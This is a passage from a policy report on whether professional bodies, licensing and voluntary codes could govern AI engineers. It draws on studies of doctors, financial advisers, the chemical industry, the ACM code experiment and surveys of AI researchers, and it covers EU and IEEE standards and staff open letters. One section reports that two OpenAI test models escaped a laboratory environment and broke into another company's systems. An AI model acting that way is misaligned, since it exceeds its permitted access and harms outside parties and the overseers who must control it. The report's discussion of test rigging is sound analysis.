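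Allensworth and Gallagher compare American discipline with the British system, where outsiders have had a larger role since the reforms that followed the Shipman case. They coded five years of decisions by Tennessee's medical board and two years by the British medical tribunal. Tennessee's board often let doctors continue to practise after serious misconduct, such as trading drugs for sex, and the British tribunal was harsher. They attribute this leniency to the American boards' lack of legal training as well as their sympathy for colleagues. But the study covers only one state and one country, with very different health systems, and only doctors whom somebody had already decided to pursue. It also can't distinguish the effect of lay members from the effects of legal advice, written guidance or a tribunal separate from the investigators.

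A few outside members might help a body like ACM, which investigates a handful of complaints a year under its code. But without paid investigators and reports from employers, the number of cases will stay low however its members behave.

### What happens to people after misconduct

McIntosh and colleagues cite research in which 20% to 39% of doctors investigated for severe wrongdoing, depending on the offence, later returned to practice, sometimes in another state. In a study of 280 serious cases, 97% involved repeated wrongdoing, and in at least a fifth someone had ignored a report. The study included only cases that came to light, so they may not be typical.

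The largest study of what happens after misconduct concerns American financial advisers. They must register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a self-regulatory body of the kind DeMarzo and his co-authors modelled. The Authority publishes each adviser's employment and disciplinary history in a free database, BrokerCheck. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used these records for 2005 to 2015, covering 1.2 million people according to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*.

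About 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15% did. About a third of those with a record had offended more than once. Egan and colleagues estimated in an earlier draft that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did were working in financial services again within a year. If those who kept their jobs stayed, at least 70% of offenders were still in the industry a year later. The firms that hired the dismissed advisers had worse misconduct records and paid less. Egan and colleagues think some firms in effect specialise in misconduct and sell to customers who don't check. Misconduct was more common in counties with older, less educated and richer populations.

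The study counts only misconduct that somebody detected and recorded, and a customer dispute can end in a payment without proof of wrongdoing. Careful firms may also record more. Still, the records follow individuals from firm to firm, which few other professions allow, and they show the effect of dismissing someone who keeps the right to work. A machine learning engineer dismissed for faking a safety test would probably find a new job more easily than these advisers, because the next employer would have no equivalent of BrokerCheck to consult. Licensing would prevent this only if the board was willing to revoke licences, and the medical studies suggest that many boards hesitate to do so.

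### Voluntary codes among firms

The best-studied voluntary code is Responsible Care, launched in 1989 by a trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made most of America's chemicals. Public opinion of the industry had collapsed after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands. Members had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes set no limits on pollution, companies assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

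*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the code worked. Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their toxic chemical releases to the government. King and Lenox used these reports for 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, and compared each plant with others of its size in the same branch of the industry.

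Dirtier companies were more likely to join. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some statistical models they improved more slowly. The whole industry cut its toxic releases by nearly half over the period, but the acceleration after 1990 came from non-members. King and Lenox suggest that membership shielded poor performers by making them look respectable, while critics turned their attention to companies that had not joined.

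The difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when the study compared each company only with itself over time. The negative result could also have arisen because members reported their pollution more honestly or had less room to improve. The safer reading is that the code made no measurable difference to pollution.

Later researchers had more years of data and dealt more directly with the problem that members choose to join. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used outside influences on a company's decision to join to separate the effect of the code from differences between companies that join and those that don't. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite this study and King and Lenox's as evidence that voluntary programmes can be counterproductive, but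 note that other researchers find such programmes quite effective.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found a better result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, which compared 2,963 plants over the same years and concluded that members of Responsible Care had fewer accidents. Their method assumes that pressure from pollution regulators pushes companies to join but has no direct effect on accidents. That is open to doubt, because a company under pressure over pollution might also run its plants more carefully. If both results are right, they fit the theory about who bears the harm. An explosion injures a company's own workers and damages its own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

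The chemical industry tightened the code afterwards. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* explains that from 2005 every member needed certification by an independent third party. King says in his account for the Tuck School of Business that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that many consider successful. Nuclear companies were few and faced less competition, and a government regulator oversaw them. The institute twice gave that regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. A comparison of two cases can't show which of these differences mattered.

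A voluntary safety code among AI developers would have some of the nuclear industry's advantages because there are few companies, but these companies compete much harder than nuclear operators do. Engineers who belong to a professional body would add something the chemical industry lacked only if they could report a company that signed the code and ignored it.

### What a study of machine learning would need

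King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because nobody collects the data. They could do it because the law made every large plant report its pollution, whether or not it had joined the code, and because the reports began two years before the code did. For machine learning, each kind of study would need something similar:

| Question | What researchers could count elsewhere | What they would need in machine learning |
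|---|---|---|
| Does a licence improve results? | Deaths per 100,000 births, by state, before and after the law | Failures per system in use, with and without licensed engineers, before and after the law |
| Does the profession discipline its members? | Board actions, checked against hospital and malpractice records | Findings against members, checked against dismissals, lawsuits and regulators' cases |
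| What happens to offenders? | Job histories and misconduct records for 1.2 million advisers | A register that follows engineers from one employer to the next |
| Do firms that sign a code do better? | Toxic releases from every large plant | Results of the same safety tests for every developer, including those that did not sign |

The biggest obstacle to studying rules for the most capable models would be the small number of serious incidents. Suppose five developers each have one serious incident a year, and a licensing law halves the rate. There would be about 20 incidents in the four years before the law and about 10 in the four years after. That difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and eight years is long enough for the models, companies and tests to change completely. Researchers would have to count smaller, more frequent events instead, such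 as skipped tests, faults found after release, or cases where an outside evaluator got a different result from the developer. These events would also have to predict serious harm, and nobody could confirm that they do without more serious incidents.

Ordinary business software offers better prospects for a statistical test. Governments buy many AI systems, so a government considering BCS's proposal for compulsory registration could first require a registered engineer on a random half of its contracts, then compare errors, complaints and cost between the two halves. Random selection would avoid the problem in the Responsible Care studies, where companies chose for themselves whether to join. The test would provide little evidence about the most dangerous models, but it would show whether registration improves everyday work and how much it adds to the price.

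## Experiments and surveys of software and machine learning engineers

ACM cannot stop anyone from working, so its code of ethics is its main way to influence how engineers behave. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether reading the code changes what developers say they would do, and found no effect. Surveys show that many AI researchers support regulation, but workplace studies suggest that engineers often lack the power to act on their concerns.

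### An experiment with ACM's code

McNamara and his co-authors recruited 63 undergraduates from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half learned only that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others learned that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version and could open the full text. Everyone then considered 11 situations, such as whether to take company data home on a personal hard drive or stay late at work, and either chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

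Most of the situations came from questions that programmers had posted online. The researchers preferred situations on which a trial group had disagreed, because people can answer easy questions without a code. Among both students and professionals, those who had seen the code did not respond significantly differently from those who hadn't in any of the 11 situations. The same was true when the researchers counted only the students who had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the background page. They did not track whether the professionals read the code.

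One situation bears directly on external safety standards. Participants had to say whether they would write software like Volkswagen's, which detected emissions tests and kept diesel cars within the pollution limit only during those tests.

| Group | Would build it | Unsure | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who saw the code | 5 (17%) | 1 | 23 |
| Students who did not | 7 (21%) | 3 | 24 |
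| Professionals who saw the code | 21 (43%) | 1 | 27 |
| Professionals who did not | 21 (38%) | 3 | 32 |

The published counts label the two actions only A and B, but A must be building the software. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would have built it, so at most the other 44 would have, but 47 students chose B.

Overall, 40% of the professionals said they would have built the software, about twice the share of students. A questionnaire cannot show what people would do with a manager waiting for an answer. Volkswagen's engineers objected to management but did not go to the authorities. Still, a regulator that relies on companies to run their own safety tests should not assume that nearly every engineer would refuse to rig one.

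All 12 students who would have built the software were among the 44 who had not mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. McNamara and colleagues suggest that helping developers connect their decisions with notorious cases might work better than a code of ethics. That is plausible, but the study did not randomly assign students to know about the scandal, and those who follow such news may have been more careful to begin with.

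### What the experiment leaves open

The groups, of 49 and 56 professionals, were too small to rule out a modest effect. If the code raised the share choosing the better action in one situation from 45% to 55%, a standard statistical test would detect the change only about one time in six, and less often after a correction for testing 11 situations at once. Detecting it reliably would take about 390 people in each group.

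The design also compared the code with a general promise of high ethical standards, and did not include a group that heard nothing about ethics. Participants got only a brief reading. They had no training in the code, no colleagues who had agreed to follow it, and nothing to lose by ignoring it. People who answer a questionnaire alone lack the assurance, central to Strümke and colleagues' argument, that others will refuse too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that handing out a code is not enough, but very weak evidence about the effect of a body that can discipline its members.

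Earlier studies of codes of ethics in other fields had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. They modelled their own experiment on one of those two, a 1998 study of business students. In computing, Corrêa and colleagues cite several other studies to support the view that guidelines alone do not change professionals' decisions.

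Teaching may not do much better. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a paper on how computer science students in Canada and the United States choose jobs, describes a 2022 study in which few students taking a computing ethics course referred to the ethical theories they had learned when they explained their decisions. That doesn't prove the course failed, since a person can act well without naming a theory.

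The same paper describes "ethical fading", in which people make unethical choices while believing they are keeping to their principles. Euphemisms and gradual changes make this easier. An engineer who cuts a safety test by 5% before each of ten releases ends up running about 60% of the original test, although no single cut looked like a decision to skip it. A legal minimum would set a known limit on these cuts, whereas a code that asks for thorough testing relies on the engineer to notice the drift. This is an argument for the detailed external standards that Freidson's theory predicts professions will resist most.

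The experiment is also eight years old and used situations from ordinary software work. An engineer who now reviews code from AI agents may find it easier to approve a shortcut than to write one.

### What AI researchers say about regulation

In September and October 2019, 524 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, answered a survey on AI governance, about 17% of those invited. They put high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little in national militaries. A strong majority wanted machine learning institutions to review research for possible harms before publication.

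Those answers are encouraging for a body like AAAI, since researchers seemed willing to trust a scientific society with public responsibilities. But review before publication is mostly self-regulation, because researchers would be checking each other's papers. It also wouldn't cover a company that sells a model without publishing how it works.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report a much larger and more recent survey. In June and July 2024, they emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses. Their stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the analysed responses came from 4.3% of those invited. Of these respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and a quarter of those who named a country worked in the United States.

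Two thirds agreed that "the people who create AI systems should be held responsible" for the systems' effects in the real world. O'Donovan and colleagues were surprised by so much support for accountability. But a researcher at an AI company could take "the people who create AI systems" to mean the company, agree with the statement, and still oppose a law that fined the company's engineers.

The low response rate also matters, because people who care about responsibility are more likely to answer a survey about it. If only 40% of nonrespondents held the same view, support among everyone invited would be about 41%.

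In the summer and autumn of 2024, Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 people it classed as AI experts. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that more of them feared the US government would do too little to regulate AI than feared it would do too much. However, 53% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 55% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

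The experts' confidence in companies seems to depend on where they work. Among those at colleges and universities, 60% lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% at private companies, although both groups viewed the government similarly. A professional society made up mostly of academics would therefore probably push harder for outside checks on companies than one made up of the companies' own staff. Experts who want regulation but doubt the government's competence might also welcome a professional body that wrote the technical parts of the regulation.

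### How much depends on the question

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers to name their single greatest worry about AI. Only 3.4% named existential risk, such as human extinction, and the paper presents this as a corrective to the attention such risks receive. Yet in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. AI safety specialists rated their agreement at 4.7 out of 5 on average, while the academics and engineers averaged between 3.7 and 4.0.

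Both results can be true, because a person can take a risk seriously without ranking it first. The most common worry in the larger survey was malicious use, at 10.6%, which could include the weapons that American state laws on frontier models are meant to address. The 3.4% figure is therefore a poor guide to whether researchers would support compulsory testing for dangerous abilities.

Researchers may also want safety measures without wanting a law. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* asked about 250 AI researchers what should happen about AI systems that might have experiences of their own. These are some of the average answers on a scale from −2 to 2, where 0 is neutral:

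| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 0.79 |
| Governments should pass regulation now | −0.09 |
| Governments should ban such systems | −0.91 |
| Governments should never regulate them | −1.17 |

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) concerns an unusual and speculative danger, so researchers might be more willing to regulate something like help with hacking. But the pattern fits a group that prefers developers to act first and wants the law as a backup.

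According to *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), an earlier report on the 2024 survey, AI researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning more in how people use AI than in how researchers develop it. They also disagree with the public about who should be responsible for using AI safely. One would expect these views from an occupation that is, in Abbott's terms, defending its jurisdiction. They suggest that researchers would accept rules on the uses of AI more readily than rules on how to train a model.

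Most of the researchers in the UCL survey wanted advanced AI models to be open source, although the survey did not define "open source". Judging by these answers, a profession that followed its members' wishes would be more likely to oppose the ban on open release that Sharma imagined than to adopt it.

The largest of these surveys took place in 2024, when AI models were much weaker than they are now, so opinions may well have shifted.

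### Engineers who raise a concern at work

Engineers can support regulation in a survey without risk, but they can lose their jobs for raising a concern at work. In August 2023 BCS surveyed its UK members about ethics, and 1,304 replied, which is probably only a few per cent of those invited, given the size of its membership. BCS's *Living with AI and emerging technologies* reports that 19% of respondents had faced an ethical challenge at work in the past year. It also says that about a third of members face one each year, but that figure is right only if it includes the 12% who were not sure.

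Of those who answered a question about support from their organisation, 41% said they had received none, and 35% had received only informal help, such as a talk with a manager. Of those without support, 13% said they had been threatened with dismissal or disciplinary action, or had left their jobs. That 13% is about 13 people if only those who had definitely faced a challenge answered the question, which is too few to show how common retaliation is but enough to show that it happens.

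Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, surveyed 217 software practitioners in many countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the 181 who answered the question, 38% had at some time been asked by their employer to contribute to software they considered unethical. Among those who saw ethical problems in their employer's software:

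- 61% felt that the employer valued their opinions on these problems
- 25% could rarely or never intervene
- 27% of those who answered said that telling senior colleagues rarely or never affected the final product

Most of these practitioners could therefore intervene at least sometimes. Women and Black respondents were more likely than men and white respondents to say that their opinions counted. However, the two largest groups in the sample were white men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones, so the effects of sex, race and country are hard to separate.

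Of the 22 people who said their company put release deadlines first, 14 said this interfered with ethical considerations. So did 14 of the 25 who said their company put satisfying investors first. These groups are very small, but a compulsory safety test would face the same deadline pressure.

Other researchers have found engineers with less influence. For a 2023 study, David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21. The engineers' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even those in fairly strong positions often could not resolve their concerns, because they feared for their own security or because their company's incentives conflicted with doing so. Widder and colleagues concluded that engineers need help building collective power as well as recognising ethical problems.

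The two studies' findings probably differ partly because they covered different problems. Olson and colleagues focused on issues such as privacy, accessibility and transparency, while the engineers Widder studied also worried about military work, surveillance and manipulative advertising. An engineer can often make an app easier for blind people to use without threatening the company's business, but stopping a military contract is much harder. Delaying an important model over a failed safety test is more like stopping a military contract, so Widder's findings may be the better guide to what would happen in an AI company.

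Some companies employ staff specifically to raise ethical problems. Sanna Ali and colleagues studied such staff in 2023 and found three obstacles to their work: the companies put product launches first, ethics was hard to express in the metrics that managers reward, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the staff relied on. Staff who raised problems did so at personal risk, especially those from marginalised backgrounds.

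*Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) adds that practitioners who repeatedly raise concerns about fairness suffer emotional and moral fatigue. Colleagues may play down the concerns of isolated practitioners, which makes a system more likely to go into use without proper scrutiny. The paper recommends making ethical review a normal step in development, so that it does not depend on a few determined people. A law that requires a test has a similar effect, because an engineer who insists on running the test can cite the law.

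The Illinois Act's whistleblower protection would help only some of these engineers, because most of the concerns in these studies involve privacy, fairness or accessibility, not catastrophic risk. The Dublin proposal's protection against dismissal would more directly help engineers who refuse to approve a system.

### From members' opinions to an association's position

Lack of concern does not seem to be the main problem. In the ACM experiment, 100 of the 105 professionals thought ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation, yet 42 of them would have built the software that evades a test. To help its members comply with a safety standard, an association would probably achieve more by paying for legal advice, or by taking up a complaint without naming the member who made it, than by rewriting its code of ethics.

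It is harder to predict whether an association would lobby for such a standard. ACM and the IEEE Computer Society both drew their members from computing, yet they took opposite positions on the Texas licence. Leaders and committees decide a society's position, and they weigh its income, reputation and relations with employers as well as members' opinions.

A professional body can call for more than its members have endorsed, as BCS did. In its 2023 survey, 81% of respondents thought it important for technologists to demonstrate their ethical credentials through recognised professional standards. BCS used the survey to argue that everyone in a high-stakes IT role, particularly in AI, should be a registered professional. A member could agree with the survey question and still object to compulsory registration, with its fees and the risk of being struck off. BCS relied instead on the YouGov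 poll of the public for its later campaign.

General support for regulation is probably a poor guide for the same reason. Most of these surveys asked about AI regulation or responsibility in the abstract, where respondents risked nothing by agreeing. An association deciding its position on a testing law would learn more by asking members whether they would sign the test reports themselves, and whether they would still support the law if signing a false report could end their careers.

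## How engineers have influenced AI standards in practice

Engineers have influenced rules on AI mostly as company employees, invited experts or signatories of open letters. Professional bodies have had less influence, with the partial exception of IEEE, which writes standards itself.

### European harmonised standards

The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For example, these systems must be accurate, and a person must be able to oversee them. Technical standards supply the detail. Some are harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission has requested and then formally recognised. If a company follows one, regulators presume that its system meets the matching requirements of the Act. The people who write these standards therefore decide much of what the Act requires in practice.

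Writing one normally takes six steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards organisations. In May 2023 it asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.
2. The two organisations' joint committee on AI, known as JTC 21, divides the work among working groups. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, nominate the experts.
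3. The experts draft the text and try to reach consensus.
4. The national bodies publish the draft for comment and vote on it.
5. The experts deal with the comments, and the national bodies normally vote again. Larger countries' votes count for more.
6. The Commission checks the result against the Act. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which gives the standard its legal effect.

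Engineers do much of the drafting of AI standards, but neither they nor their professional bodies have a vote of their own. A member of BCS or ACM can comment on a draft like anyone else, or ask a national standards body to nominate them. EU law gives access and public funding to organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses in standards work, but not to those that represent professions.

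In a January 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, classed 55% of JTC 21's 143 members, about 79 people, as coming from companies or consultancies. The group has a cause to promote, and some of the consultants may have had no client with a stake in the result. But a large business share is to be expected, because taking part takes so much time. An expert who spends four hours a week on a standard for two years gives up about 400 hours, or ten working weeks. A large company can easily pay for that, while an engineer whose employer isn't interested has to do it unpaid. Experts in a working group formally take part in a personal capacity, even when their employers pay for their time.

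The standards are running late. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, reached public comment only in October 2025. That month, CEN and CENELEC agreed to let urgent drafts skip the final vote if the earlier one went well, and they hoped to finish by the last quarter of 2026. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the standards weren't ready. The proposal set final dates of December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. There is no good evidence that anyone on the committee stalled on purpose, but the episode shows that technical experts can delay a law without opposing it if they take a long time to agree.

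These standards do not cover the most capable general-purpose models. For those, the Commission relied on a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs, and about 1,000 people and organisations could comment on the drafts. The final version appeared in July 2025, less than a year after the work began. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. The chairs probably had more direct influence on the text than any professional body has had on an AI rule, but the Commission picked them for their individual expertise, and they had no members to answer to.

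### Individual and company votes at IEEE

IEEE gives engineers a more direct role. Its 7000 series deals with the ethics of automated systems. IEEE 7000, published in 2021, sets out a process for finding ethical problems during design, and other standards in the series cover transparency and algorithmic bias.

IEEE projects can use individual voting, in which each person has one vote, or entity voting, in which each company or other organisation has one vote. Under the individual method, IEEE's rules tell participants to declare their affiliations and act independently of their employers. The group that developed IEEE 7000 used this method.

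A draft passes if at least 75% of the voting group return their ballots and at least 75% of those who vote yes or no approve it. If 100 people vote yes or no and 30 of them work for one company, those 30 can block the draft by voting no together. Under the entity method, their company would have one vote and could not block the draft alone.

Company dominance and undisclosed ties have been a problem at IEEE, though not in the 7000 series. In 2006 it suspended its 802.20 working group on mobile broadband after complaints that a few companies dominated the group and that some participants had not disclosed ties to them. It later gave each company in the group one vote. This entity method makes it clearer whose interests a vote represents, but engineers lose their own votes. The individual method lets engineers vote for themselves and relies on them to do so honestly, which the two volunteers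 in the *Hydrolevel* case did not.

The 7000 series has had some influence outside IEEE. International standards organisations adopted IEEE 7000 in 2022, and in 2023 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a study of how IEEE's standards might support the AI Act. But EU law lets only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI produce harmonised standards, so IEEE's text can reach European law only if one of them adopts it. IEEE 7000 also describes a process, with steps such as asking whom a system will affect and turning those people's values into design requirements. It sets no pass mark, so a regulator can't use it to determine whether a model is safe enough to release.

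### Statements, consultations and California's bills

ACM has technology policy committees for the United States and Europe, which publish statements and answer government consultations. In October 2022 they jointly issued nine principles for responsible algorithmic systems, including auditability and accountability. The AI Act contains similar ideas, but the statement cannot have been their source because the Commission had proposed the Act 18 months earlier.

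The Act's preamble refers instead to seven principles from an expert group that the Commission appointed in 2018. The group's 52 members included employees of Google, IBM and SAP, as well as Raja Chatila, a robotics professor who chaired IEEE's initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems. IEEE's ideas may have reached the Act through him, but he was only one of the members and served as an invited expert.

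California offers a better test because the legislature publishes each version of a bill. One version of SB 1047, an earlier attempt to regulate powerful AI models, required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which could have exposed the person who signed to prosecution. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to legislators asking for several changes. In August legislators removed the perjury provision, dropped a proposed new regulator and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, publicly acknowledged accepting some of Anthropic's requests.

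Individual engineers took part in the debate over SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. That September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill, although several of their employers opposed it. Newsom vetoed it. Prominent computer scientists also disagreed about the bill, which Geoffrey Hinton supported and Fei-Fei Li opposed. ACM and IEEE-USA played no prominent part in the debate.

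After the veto, the governor asked Li and two other academics to lead a report on regulating frontier models. Legislators rewrote SB 53 in July 2025 to follow many of the report's recommendations, and it became law that September. Li seems to have had more influence on California law than a society with 100,000 members did. She had also co-founded an AI company, an example of how hard it is to find an expert with no commercial interest.

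A company has an advantage over a professional society when negotiating over a bill, because it can tell legislators which clause would delay its product and stop opposing the bill if it gets what it wants. A society whose members disagree struggles to do either. ACM's general principles avoid that disagreement but contain little that a legislator could put in a statute.

### Conference rules on papers

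Researchers have had more success in regulating their own publications. In 2020 the NeurIPS conference began requiring authors to write a statement on the broader effects of their work, including possible harms. Reviewers could refer a paper to ethics specialists. The organisers rejected only a handful of that year's more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds. In 2021 they replaced the statement with a checklist that covers harms among other topics. An honest "no" on the checklist is not in itself grounds for rejection.

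The foundation that runs NeurIPS is not a membership body with a register, but its organisers are researchers. Their rule changed what thousands of authors had to write within a year, much faster than legislation usually does.

The NeurIPS rule did not apply to companies' products. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, its leading model in March 2023, withheld the model's size, training data and training method, and no conference had to accept the report before the model went on sale. Ethics reviewers also rely on what authors write and do not normally test models for dangerous abilities. Conference organisers could refuse papers from companies that skip outside tests. This might make recruiting slightly harder for those companies, but they could still sell their models. NeurIPS is therefore better evidence that researchers will accept rules from their peers than that such rules would restrain their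 employers.

### Three letters from staff

Staff at AI companies have also tried to change rules by signing letters.

| | Project Maven letter (2018) | Right to Warn (2024) | *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | More than 3,000 Google employees | 13 current and former staff, six of them unnamed | 1,134 on the first day |
| Addressed to | Their own employer | AI companies | The US government |
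| Employers' response | Google gave way | OpenAI defended its existing channels | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| Binding rule that followed | None | None directly | None so far |

Project Maven was a US Defense Department programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. Google employees wanted the company to leave the project and promise never to build technology for warfare, and some resigned. In June 2018 Google announced it would not renew the contract, and then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

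No union or professional body organised the protest, and it worked because Google needed the protesters. But the result bound only Google. Palantir, a data company, took over much of the work, and Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. Strümke and colleagues described the same problem among engineers, where one person's refusal achieves little if another will do the job. Protest also became riskier. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

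The Right to Warn letter asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail. The signatories wanted anonymous concerns to reach the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. A professional body could have offered to be that organisation. State laws have since protected some whistleblowers, but the letter does not deserve sole credit, since SB 1047 already included whistleblower protections when the letter appeared.

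### Pacing the Frontier

Gold reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that the 2026 letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment and broken into another company's systems. The signatories warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

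The list grew, and IFP, an American think tank, later put the total at over 1,300. The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Executives as well as staff were therefore asking the government to make possible something they thought no company could safely do alone.

The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask of signatures on the letter's first evening, set against the number of employees that LinkedIn showed for each company:

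| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind and other Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The employee numbers include salespeople, lawyers and other non-researchers, so the share of researchers who signed must be higher. If a quarter of Anthropic's employees did technical research and all its signatories came from that group, about 39% of its researchers would have signed.

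Anthropic's staff signed at about five times the rate of Google's. People worried about AI may prefer to work at Anthropic, which presents itself as the more cautious company. Signing a letter is also easier after the chief executive has signed it. The comments on the letter's website are personal and may not represent the companies' views, but the signing rates fit the idea that an employer's attitude affects who speaks up.

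Signatories also disagreed about the letter. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes several of their comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote on the letter's website that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow down.

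Thezvi thinks the careful wording made this breadth of support possible, because people could support preparing to slow down without agreeing that the time had come. A professional society would have found such a text easier to adopt than a detailed bill. It could also have followed up by polling its members on particular tools, choosing negotiators, and speaking for its members when officials made specific proposals. The signatories had not authorised anyone to negotiate for them.

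Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Encode had also co-sponsored SB 1047. Advocacy groups have therefore been doing part of the work a professional body might do, such as drafting a common text and collecting names. They can take a position quickly because they do not have to win a vote among engineers first, but for the same reason they cannot claim to represent the profession.

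The letter's effect is hard to judge. In September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace of development, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the call. But President Trump, whose government the signatories had addressed, dismissed AI safety warnings that month as a "hoax", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei nevertheless credits the administration with some progress, citing a White House accord that favoured placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and an incident hotline with China.

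Officials were also under pressure before the letter appeared. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in mid-July that fears about hacking had twice that summer forced the administration to improvise regulation, first over Anthropic's models and then over one of OpenAI's. The letter probably made it easier for executives and policy groups to argue for coordination. IFP, for example, cited it at the start of a set of recommendations to Congress and the government. The security incidents are a more likely cause of the government's own actions.

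### The laboratories' proposals and who would sit on the board

Two weeks before the letter, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a permanent body to test the most capable models. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, takes as a model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American brokers' self-regulator. Under his plan:

- a model would count as frontier-class if it passed certain scores on benchmarks, which the body would update regularly
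- companies would at first share such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release
- once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market
- the money would come mostly from industry, to pay for expert staff and computing
- the body could coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories if necessary

The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that independent experts would hold a majority, alongside members from industry and government, although Hassabis's essay does not give proportions. An engineer could sit on the board as an expert, but no seats would be reserved for engineers, and no professional body would nominate members. The essay mentions laboratory staff mainly as people their employers should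 vet.

FINRA examines and registers individual brokers and can bar them from the industry. Hassabis borrowed its funding model and its relationship with government but not its register of individuals. That omission makes sense for a body that tests models, because it can judge a model without knowing who built it. But it also means that an engineer who rigged a test would face no penalty from the body.

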